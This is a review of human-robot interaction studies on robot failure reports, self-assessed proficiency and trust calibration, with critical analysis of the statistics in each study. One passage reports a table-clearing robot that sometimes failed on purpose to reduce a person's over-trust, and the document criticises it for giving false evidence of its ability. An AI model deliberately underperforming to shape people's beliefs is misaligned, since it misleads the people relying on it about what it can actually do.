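*Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people could identify the cause of a failure from what a robot told them. Yanco was the senior author, and Han and Crandall were coauthors. The set-up resembled the Fetch scenario. A mobile robot had to take a screw from a bin and put it in a caddy for a kit of gearbox parts. In one version the bin was empty, in another the experimenter moved the bin while the robot looked for screws, and in a third the caddy was out of reach.

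The robot ran on a behaviour tree, a branching plan of goals and actions. The researchers compared three ways of reporting a failure:

- The baseline robot said, "I could not complete my task."
- The reactive robot waited for an action to fail and then named the action and the part of the task it had prevented. One of its sentences was, "I could not pick screw because I was not able to detect screw."
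- The proactive robot had extra checks in its tree, close relatives of the alignment checkers from Brigham Young. It spoke as soon as one of its assumptions failed, giving the failed assumption as the reason it would not be able to do the next part.

The researchers recruited 186 participants online. Each participant watched three videos and saw each kind of report and each kind of failure once. After each video, they picked the cause of the failure from a list. The table gives the share who picked correctly.

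| Failure | Baseline | Reactive | Proactive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Bin moved | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| Caddy out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |

The proactive report was significantly better than the others for all three failures. The reactive report was no better than the baseline when the experimenter moved the bin, probably because viewers could see that happen.

When the bin was empty, 52% of those who heard the reactive report wrongly thought that it contained screws the robot had failed to detect, compared with 5% with the baseline. The reactive robot's statement was true, as it had not detected a screw, but it misled these people. On a real production line, they might have checked the camera instead of refilling the bin.

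Participants were also more confident than their answers justified. On a seven-point scale, they rated their confidence in the cause at 5.2 on average after the baseline report, although most were wrong about two of the three failures. The averages were 5.7 after the reactive report and 6.0 after the proactive report. Asking people whether they understood is therefore a poor substitute for testing them.

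LeMasurier and colleagues recommend proactive systems, which participants also rated as more intelligent and more trustworthy. Average trust was 4.5 out of 7 for the proactive robot, 4.1 for the reactive one and 3.7 for the baseline. Of the 186 participants, 127 preferred the proactive explanation. But the proactive robot spoke earlier and also gave a cause, so the experiment does not establish how much the timing contributed. Participants' ratings of the timing do not settle this, because they judged the reactive robot's timing more appropriate than the baseline's even though both spoke at the same point. The content of a report seems to have affected how timely it felt. Testing a robot that gave the same cause as the proactive robot, but only after it had failed, would separate the effect of timing from the effect of giving a cause.

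The study tested comprehension more than projection, since nobody had to refill a bin or move a caddy. The researchers inserted the checks by hand and generated the sentences from templates, which made the grammar odd. They planned to compare the templates with explanations from large language models. Those explanations might read better, but better wording would not have corrected the false impression about the empty bin.

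### How the robot reads the person

In the last stage of the interaction flow, the robot uses the person's behaviour to judge whether its understanding of the task matches theirs. Norton and colleagues distinguish four kinds of event. A correction repairs something the robot has already done, such as a badly sorted bin. An intervention changes what the robot will do next. A modification changes the surroundings, for example by putting a screw within reach. Communications include questions, commands and gestures.

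Corrections are the most direct sign of a mismatch, and the other events are harder to interpret. Frequent messages may mean that a team is coordinating well or that the person keeps having to repeat an instruction. A modification may show that the person understands the robot's limits, or it may be useless, like turning the oversized screw, so Norton and colleagues want researchers to report both kinds. Silence after a confident report can be a good sign, but the person may also have stopped paying attention.

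Interventions are particularly hard to interpret. If the robot warns that it will probably fail to pick up a screw and the person picks it up instead, that counts as successful projection at the previous stage. At this stage, the same action counts as an intervention, which Norton and colleagues treat as a possible sign of misalignment. A robot would have to record whether it gave a warning first, because a person who intervenes without one has probably noticed a problem that the robot missed, while a person who was warned may simply have believed the robot.

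The robot can also use slower or less deliberate signals. A person who stares at one spot for a long time may be trying to work out what the robot is doing. A long discussion after the task suggests that the robot did something other than what the person wanted, and so does a large difference between when the person and the robot expected the task to finish. For most of these measures, the robot needs a baseline from earlier experience, such as how long people normally look or talk, to recognize unusual cases.

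With such records, a robot could learn which of its reports lead to fewer follow-up questions and adjust its style. In 2022, Norton and colleagues knew of no robot explicitly designed to do this. Optimising only for fewer questions would be risky, because people who wrongly believe they have understood a report have no reason to ask about it, and people in the 2024 experiment were confident about the wrong causes.

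Norton and colleagues warn that, as with the self-assessment measures, some of these still lack thorough validation and the newly proposed ones have looser definitions. Sorting a question by level of understanding, or an action by type of event, takes judgement, as coding attributes does, and there are no formal criteria for it. It is also not yet known how measures at one stage relate to those at the next. In the Fetch scenario, a longer explanation takes time away from building gearboxes but might prevent several failed attempts at a grasp. To find out whether the explanation is worth giving, a single experiment would have to measure the robot's productive time, the length of the message, the time the person takes to understand it and the number of repeated attempts.

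## Whether reports of proficiency help people trust a robot appropriately

A person can understand a robot's report perfectly and still rely on the robot too much or too little. For reports to improve a team's work through trust, five things have to happen:

1. The robot estimates its chances accurately.
2. The person understands the report.
3. The person's trust moves towards the robot's real ability.
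4. The person relies on the robot accordingly.
5. The team does better.

Norton and colleagues focus on measuring the robot's estimate of its proficiency and the person's understanding of that estimate. They say that self-assessment can "potentially" improve how people and robots work together, but mention trust calibration only in passing, when they describe the purpose of explainable AI. The claims about trust come mostly from older work by Yanco and Steinfeld. In the two-page paper *Robot confidence and trust alignment* (2013), Kaniarasu, Steinfeld, Yanco and colleagues argued that a person who shares control with a robot should ideally trust it, from moment to moment, as much as its performance warrants. This should make the team more efficient by limiting over-trust and under-trust. They also proposed ways to measure this alignment while the robot is working.

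### Confidence feedback on an obstacle course

In *Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (2013), Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, including Yanco and Steinfeld, studied how people respond when a robot shows its confidence while they operate it. Each operator took a robot through a course of boxes labelled with directions such as "turn right", which the operator could read through the robot's camera, and codes that the robot was supposed to read. The operator could leave the robot in automatic mode or take over and choose the turns. Lewis, Sycara and Walker explain in *The Role of Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* that the robot actually followed a set route in automatic mode, with planned mistakes that looked like misread codes.

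According to Yanco's lecture slides, *Designing Robots for Humans*, the operators also had to avoid hitting objects, finish quickly and do a camera-placement task, and their pay depended on how well they did. At intervals they pressed a button to show whether their trust had gone up or down. These readings showed that early mistakes had reduced trust, an effect that questionnaires after the run missed. Trust was also slow to change.

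Twelve people took part without feedback. Another sixteen saw an indicator of the robot's confidence, eight in a "semantic" form and eight in a "non-semantic" form. The labels presumably distinguish symbols that have a meaning of their own from symbols that don't. Feedback made no difference to trust, but the people who had it divided control between themselves and the robot better. They also switched modes more often and had a higher workload. Yanco concluded that a robot should give feedback only when it is failing.

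If reports can improve reliance without changing trust, the argument may hold without its claim about trust. This experiment was too small to settle the matter, since groups of 12 and 16 would usually reveal only a difference of about one standard deviation or more. The groups also differed in age, averaging 37 without feedback and 22 with it, which could have affected how they divided control. The researchers wrote in a project report, reproduced by the grants database Grantome, that status feedback can improve trust but increases workload. The project produced 19 papers, so that finding may come from a different experiment.

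Yanco's advice would save the operator's attention. But an operator who expects the robot to report when it is failing will assume that a silent robot is working, even if it has failed without detecting it.

An earlier experiment on a similar course also found a gap between trust and reliance. Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012), in *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, found that operators' trust depended more on their own actions than on the robot's performance. Kaniarasu, Steinfeld and colleagues, in *Potential Measures for Detecting Trust Changes*, reanalysed the data to see what operators did after audio warnings about wrong turns. Only 39 of 400 mode switches followed a warning. Among operators who switched after a warning, those who had received more warnings before switching tended to trust the robot less (a correlation of −0.40) but spend more of the run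 in full autonomy (0.42).

Kaniarasu and colleagues suggest that when a system keeps failing, people cannot tell its mistakes from their own and settle for the easier controls. Part of the second correlation may be an artefact of the count, because it reset at every switch and someone who stayed in automatic mode longer had more time to collect warnings.

### Informed, random and absent reports

Conlon and colleagues, who were not part of the SUCCESS project, ran a larger test for their paper at the Stanford symposium. They recruited 155 people online to guide a simulated robot across a grid 31 squares long and 8 wide. The screen showed only the robot's immediate surroundings and the ground it had already covered. Participants could drive, let the robot drive, or abort. Craters ended the task, and debris pushed the robot into a neighbouring square if it was driving itself. Participants began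 each task with 5 points towards a bonus and lost 5 for a failure, 3 for aborting and 0.1 for every move by hand.

The robot based its report on 100 simulated runs over the same course. A run gained 100 points for reaching the goal, lost 100 for hitting a crater and lost 1 for each move. The robot weighed the results above zero against those below zero to get a confidence score between −1 and 1, which it turned into one of five labels from "very bad" to "very good". The paper's formula cannot produce a negative score when the threshold is zero, so it probably contains a misprint.

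Conlon and colleagues randomly gave each participant a robot that drove well or one that moved at random about half the time. Some robots gave informed reports, and others picked a label at random. Every participant also did some tasks with no report.

Teams failed less often with informed reports than with none. The paper gives the effect size as a Cramér's V of 0.22, on a scale from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one, but its printed test statistic (19.8) and number of tasks (904) give about 0.15. Participants also aborted more tasks when they had a report, possibly because they learned from it how hard the course was. The quality of the robot's driving had a larger effect on the outcome, with a V of 0.35.

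Informed reports barely changed people's stated trust. Ratings of the robot's capability and reliability were slightly higher than without a report, but neither difference was significant (p = 0.06 and 0.25, in one-sided tests for an increase). Good driving raised both ratings by about one standard deviation. Conlon and colleagues suspect that people answered the questionnaire with the robot's driving in mind and ignored how well it judged itself.

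Conlon and colleagues also measured reliance directly, by subtracting the number of moves the person made from the number the robot made and dividing by the total. Thirty moves by the robot and ten by the person would score 0.5. People took over much more of the driving after a "bad" or "very bad" report than after a "good" or "very good" one. As on the obstacle course, the reports affected what people did more clearly than how much they said they trusted the robot.

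People also tended to follow reports that the robot had picked at random, which is the study's most worrying result. It leaves the cause of the improvement unclear, because any report might have made people more careful. Conlon and colleagues compared the failures that occurred with informed reports to those that occurred with no reports, but left random reports out of that test.

Even the informed reports are hard to interpret as self-knowledge. The robot simulated the whole course, including the craters, while the person could see only part of it, so a report gave the person information about the course as well as the robot. According to the paper, the simulations also used the robot's normal driving policy. If they left out the random moves, the "informed" reports from the badly driving robots were too confident.

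Later that year, the same researchers described an online navigation study at the IROS conference in *‘I’m Confident This Will End Poorly’* (Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, 2022). They reported better performance, more informed choices about when to let the robot drive, and increased trust. The increase in trust goes beyond what they found in the symposium paper, but whether it was an improvement depends on how good the robots were.

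### Why more trust is the wrong goal

A rise in trust helps only if people trusted the robot too little to begin with. In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill describe an experiment in which reports improved people's decisions but left their trust ratings badly calibrated. Each participant searched simulated buildings with a robot that scanned for danger first. Putting on protective gear took time, but entering a dangerous building without it was fatal and forced the team to start again. One version of the robot was always right, while the other had a faulty camera and sometimes declared a dangerous building safe. Some robots said only whether a building was safe. Others added a confidence figure, such as 78%, or described what their sensors had detected.

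The table compares robots that gave a confidence figure with robots that gave only a verdict. The analysis covered 140 people, including those who heard about the sensors.

| | Faulty robot, verdict only | Faulty robot, with confidence | Perfect robot, verdict only | Perfect robot, with confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in its ability (1 to 7) | 4.31 | 6.15 | 6.39 | 6.18 |
| Advice followed | 74.2% | 84.6% | 93.4% | 87.8% |
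| Correct decisions | 71.9% | 91.9% | 93.4% | 87.8% |
| Missions completed | 52.2% | 97.1% | 77.4% | 94.7% |

People working with the faulty robot made far better decisions when it gave confidence figures, even though they trusted it almost exactly as much as the perfect one. Trust ratings alone would have shown only a failure of calibration. Wang and colleagues suggest that people may have trusted the faulty robot more because the extra information made it more useful, which is reasonable if "trust" means trust in the robot's verdict and warning together.

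The percentages also allow an estimate of when people relied on the faulty robot. Wang and colleagues put the robot's error rate at 16.7%. If that rate applied with and without confidence figures, people who heard only verdicts overruled about 43% of the wrong ones and 22% of the right ones, while people who also heard a confidence figure overruled about 72% of the wrong ones and 4% of the right ones. These rates come much closer to measuring appropriate trust than an average rating does, because they separate the occasions when people should have relied on the robot from those when they should not.

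For the perfect robot, the confidence figures made no significant difference to any of these measures. But in a similar experiment that Lewis and colleagues describe, explanations raised trust in the more reliable robot and did not improve performance. The size of the benefit in Wang's study may therefore depend on details of the task.

A robot that tried to maximise trust could also make the team perform worse. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) describes a robot that estimated a person's trust while they cleared a table together, and chose its actions to get the best result for the team. It built trust by moving low-risk objects first, but sometimes failed on purpose to correct over-trust. Its designers tested it with 201 people in simulation and 20 people working with a real robot. Deliberate failure is an odd method when the robot could tell the person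 that it is likely to drop the next object, and it gives the person false evidence about what the robot can do.

Researchers still often ask whether feedback raises trust. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (2026), people shared control with a robot that gave sparse or rich feedback, in visual or audio form. On a cluttered sorting task, sparse visual feedback raised average trust from 4.56 to 5.52, but the other three kinds did not raise it significantly. On a shelving task, none of the four kinds raised trust significantly. More detail evidently does not guarantee more trust, but the ratings do not measure whether anyone's trust became more accurate.

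In *See What I Mean?* (2025), 37 passers-by worked with a robot to find a route when each had only part of the map. The robot had either animated or static eyes and icons, and people reported the most trust in the animated displays, although moving eyes are not evidence of how well a robot can navigate. LeMasurier and colleagues found that people trusted the proactive robot more, but this higher rating also does not show that the robot deserved more trust.

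### What a wrong report costs

How much people should rely on a robot depends on the stakes as well as the robot's ability. In Conlon and colleagues' game, players lost 3 points for driving 30 moves by hand. They lost 2 points on average if they left the whole journey to a robot with a 40% chance of failure, so it made sense to use the robot even though it often failed. Conlon and colleagues noticed that people still let the robot do some of the driving after poor reports. They wondered whether people were biased towards automation, but some may have been trying to lose fewer points.

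Under the same scoring, a wrong report can do harm in either direction. If a robot with an 80% chance of failure reports good confidence and the person lets it drive, the average loss is 4 points, compared with 3 for a person who drives all the way without hitting a crater. If a robot with a 10% chance of failure reports bad confidence, the person drives and loses 3 points instead of an average of 0.5. Needless caution adds more to the loss here than overconfidence does, but overconfidence could easily be worse with a real robot that would be expensive to lose.

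The confidence figures helped Wang's participants because the faulty camera's readings sometimes conflicted with those of the robot's other sensors, which lowered the robot's confidence when it was wrong. If all the sensors had missed the same danger, the robot would have given a wrong verdict with high confidence. People who had learned to rely on the figures might then have been less careful than people who had never heard them.

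People may learn to ignore a robot whose reports keep turning out wrong. They had little chance to do so in Conlon's study, where each set had only four tasks. But a fire-evacuation experiment described by Lewis and colleagues suggests that people sometimes follow a robot even after seeing it perform badly. The robot led people to a waiting room by a roundabout route, then guided them during a staged emergency. Even people who had rated it a poor guide followed it. In an earlier simulated version, people's ratings had matched their behaviour, so online studies may underestimate how readily people follow a bad robot under pressure.

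Israelsen and Ahmed (2017), in *Dave...I can assure you...that it's going to be all right*, give a reason not to rely on reports alone. They distinguish assurances integral to how a system works from supplemental ones, which can encourage appropriate reliance but depend heavily on how the user responds. One of their examples of safe behaviour is a vehicle that slows down when its estimated risk of collision rises. Similarly, a robot that declined jobs it was likely to fail would give some protection to a person who ignored its warnings, though it would still need a good estimate of its chances of success.

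### Keeping reports up to date

A report that is accurate before a task can mislead someone an hour later. In the Fetch scenario, a robot might correctly report a 90% chance of filling the bin and then damage its gripper on the third screw. Conlon and colleagues acknowledge that such reports can quickly become outdated on longer or more complex tasks. They used short tasks in their test and, when measuring reliance, assumed that the robot's proficiency stayed the same throughout.

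They addressed this by having the robot reassess itself when something unexpected happens. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) describes a quick statistical test that compares the robot's observations with its model's predictions while it works. *Event-Triggered Robot Self-Assessment to Aid in Autonomy Adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) applies the idea to helping people change how much of the work a robot does on its own. This fits Yanco's advice better than a constant display, because the robot doesn't have to report anything while events match its predictions.

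The robot still has to detect the change and assess how it affects the task. The simulated robot with the damaged wheel detected its drift but misjudged the consequences, so a new report would have repeated the mistake and might have seemed more believable because it was recent.

Designers also have to decide how large a surprise should trigger a report. A less sensitive trigger may leave people too little time to take over, but a more sensitive one interrupts them more often and produces more false alarms. In the 2012 data, operators who had accumulated more warnings took longer to respond to the latest one, with a correlation of 0.475. Trust is also slow to change, so a person may keep relying on the robot for a while after a correct warning, particularly if it has been working well until then.
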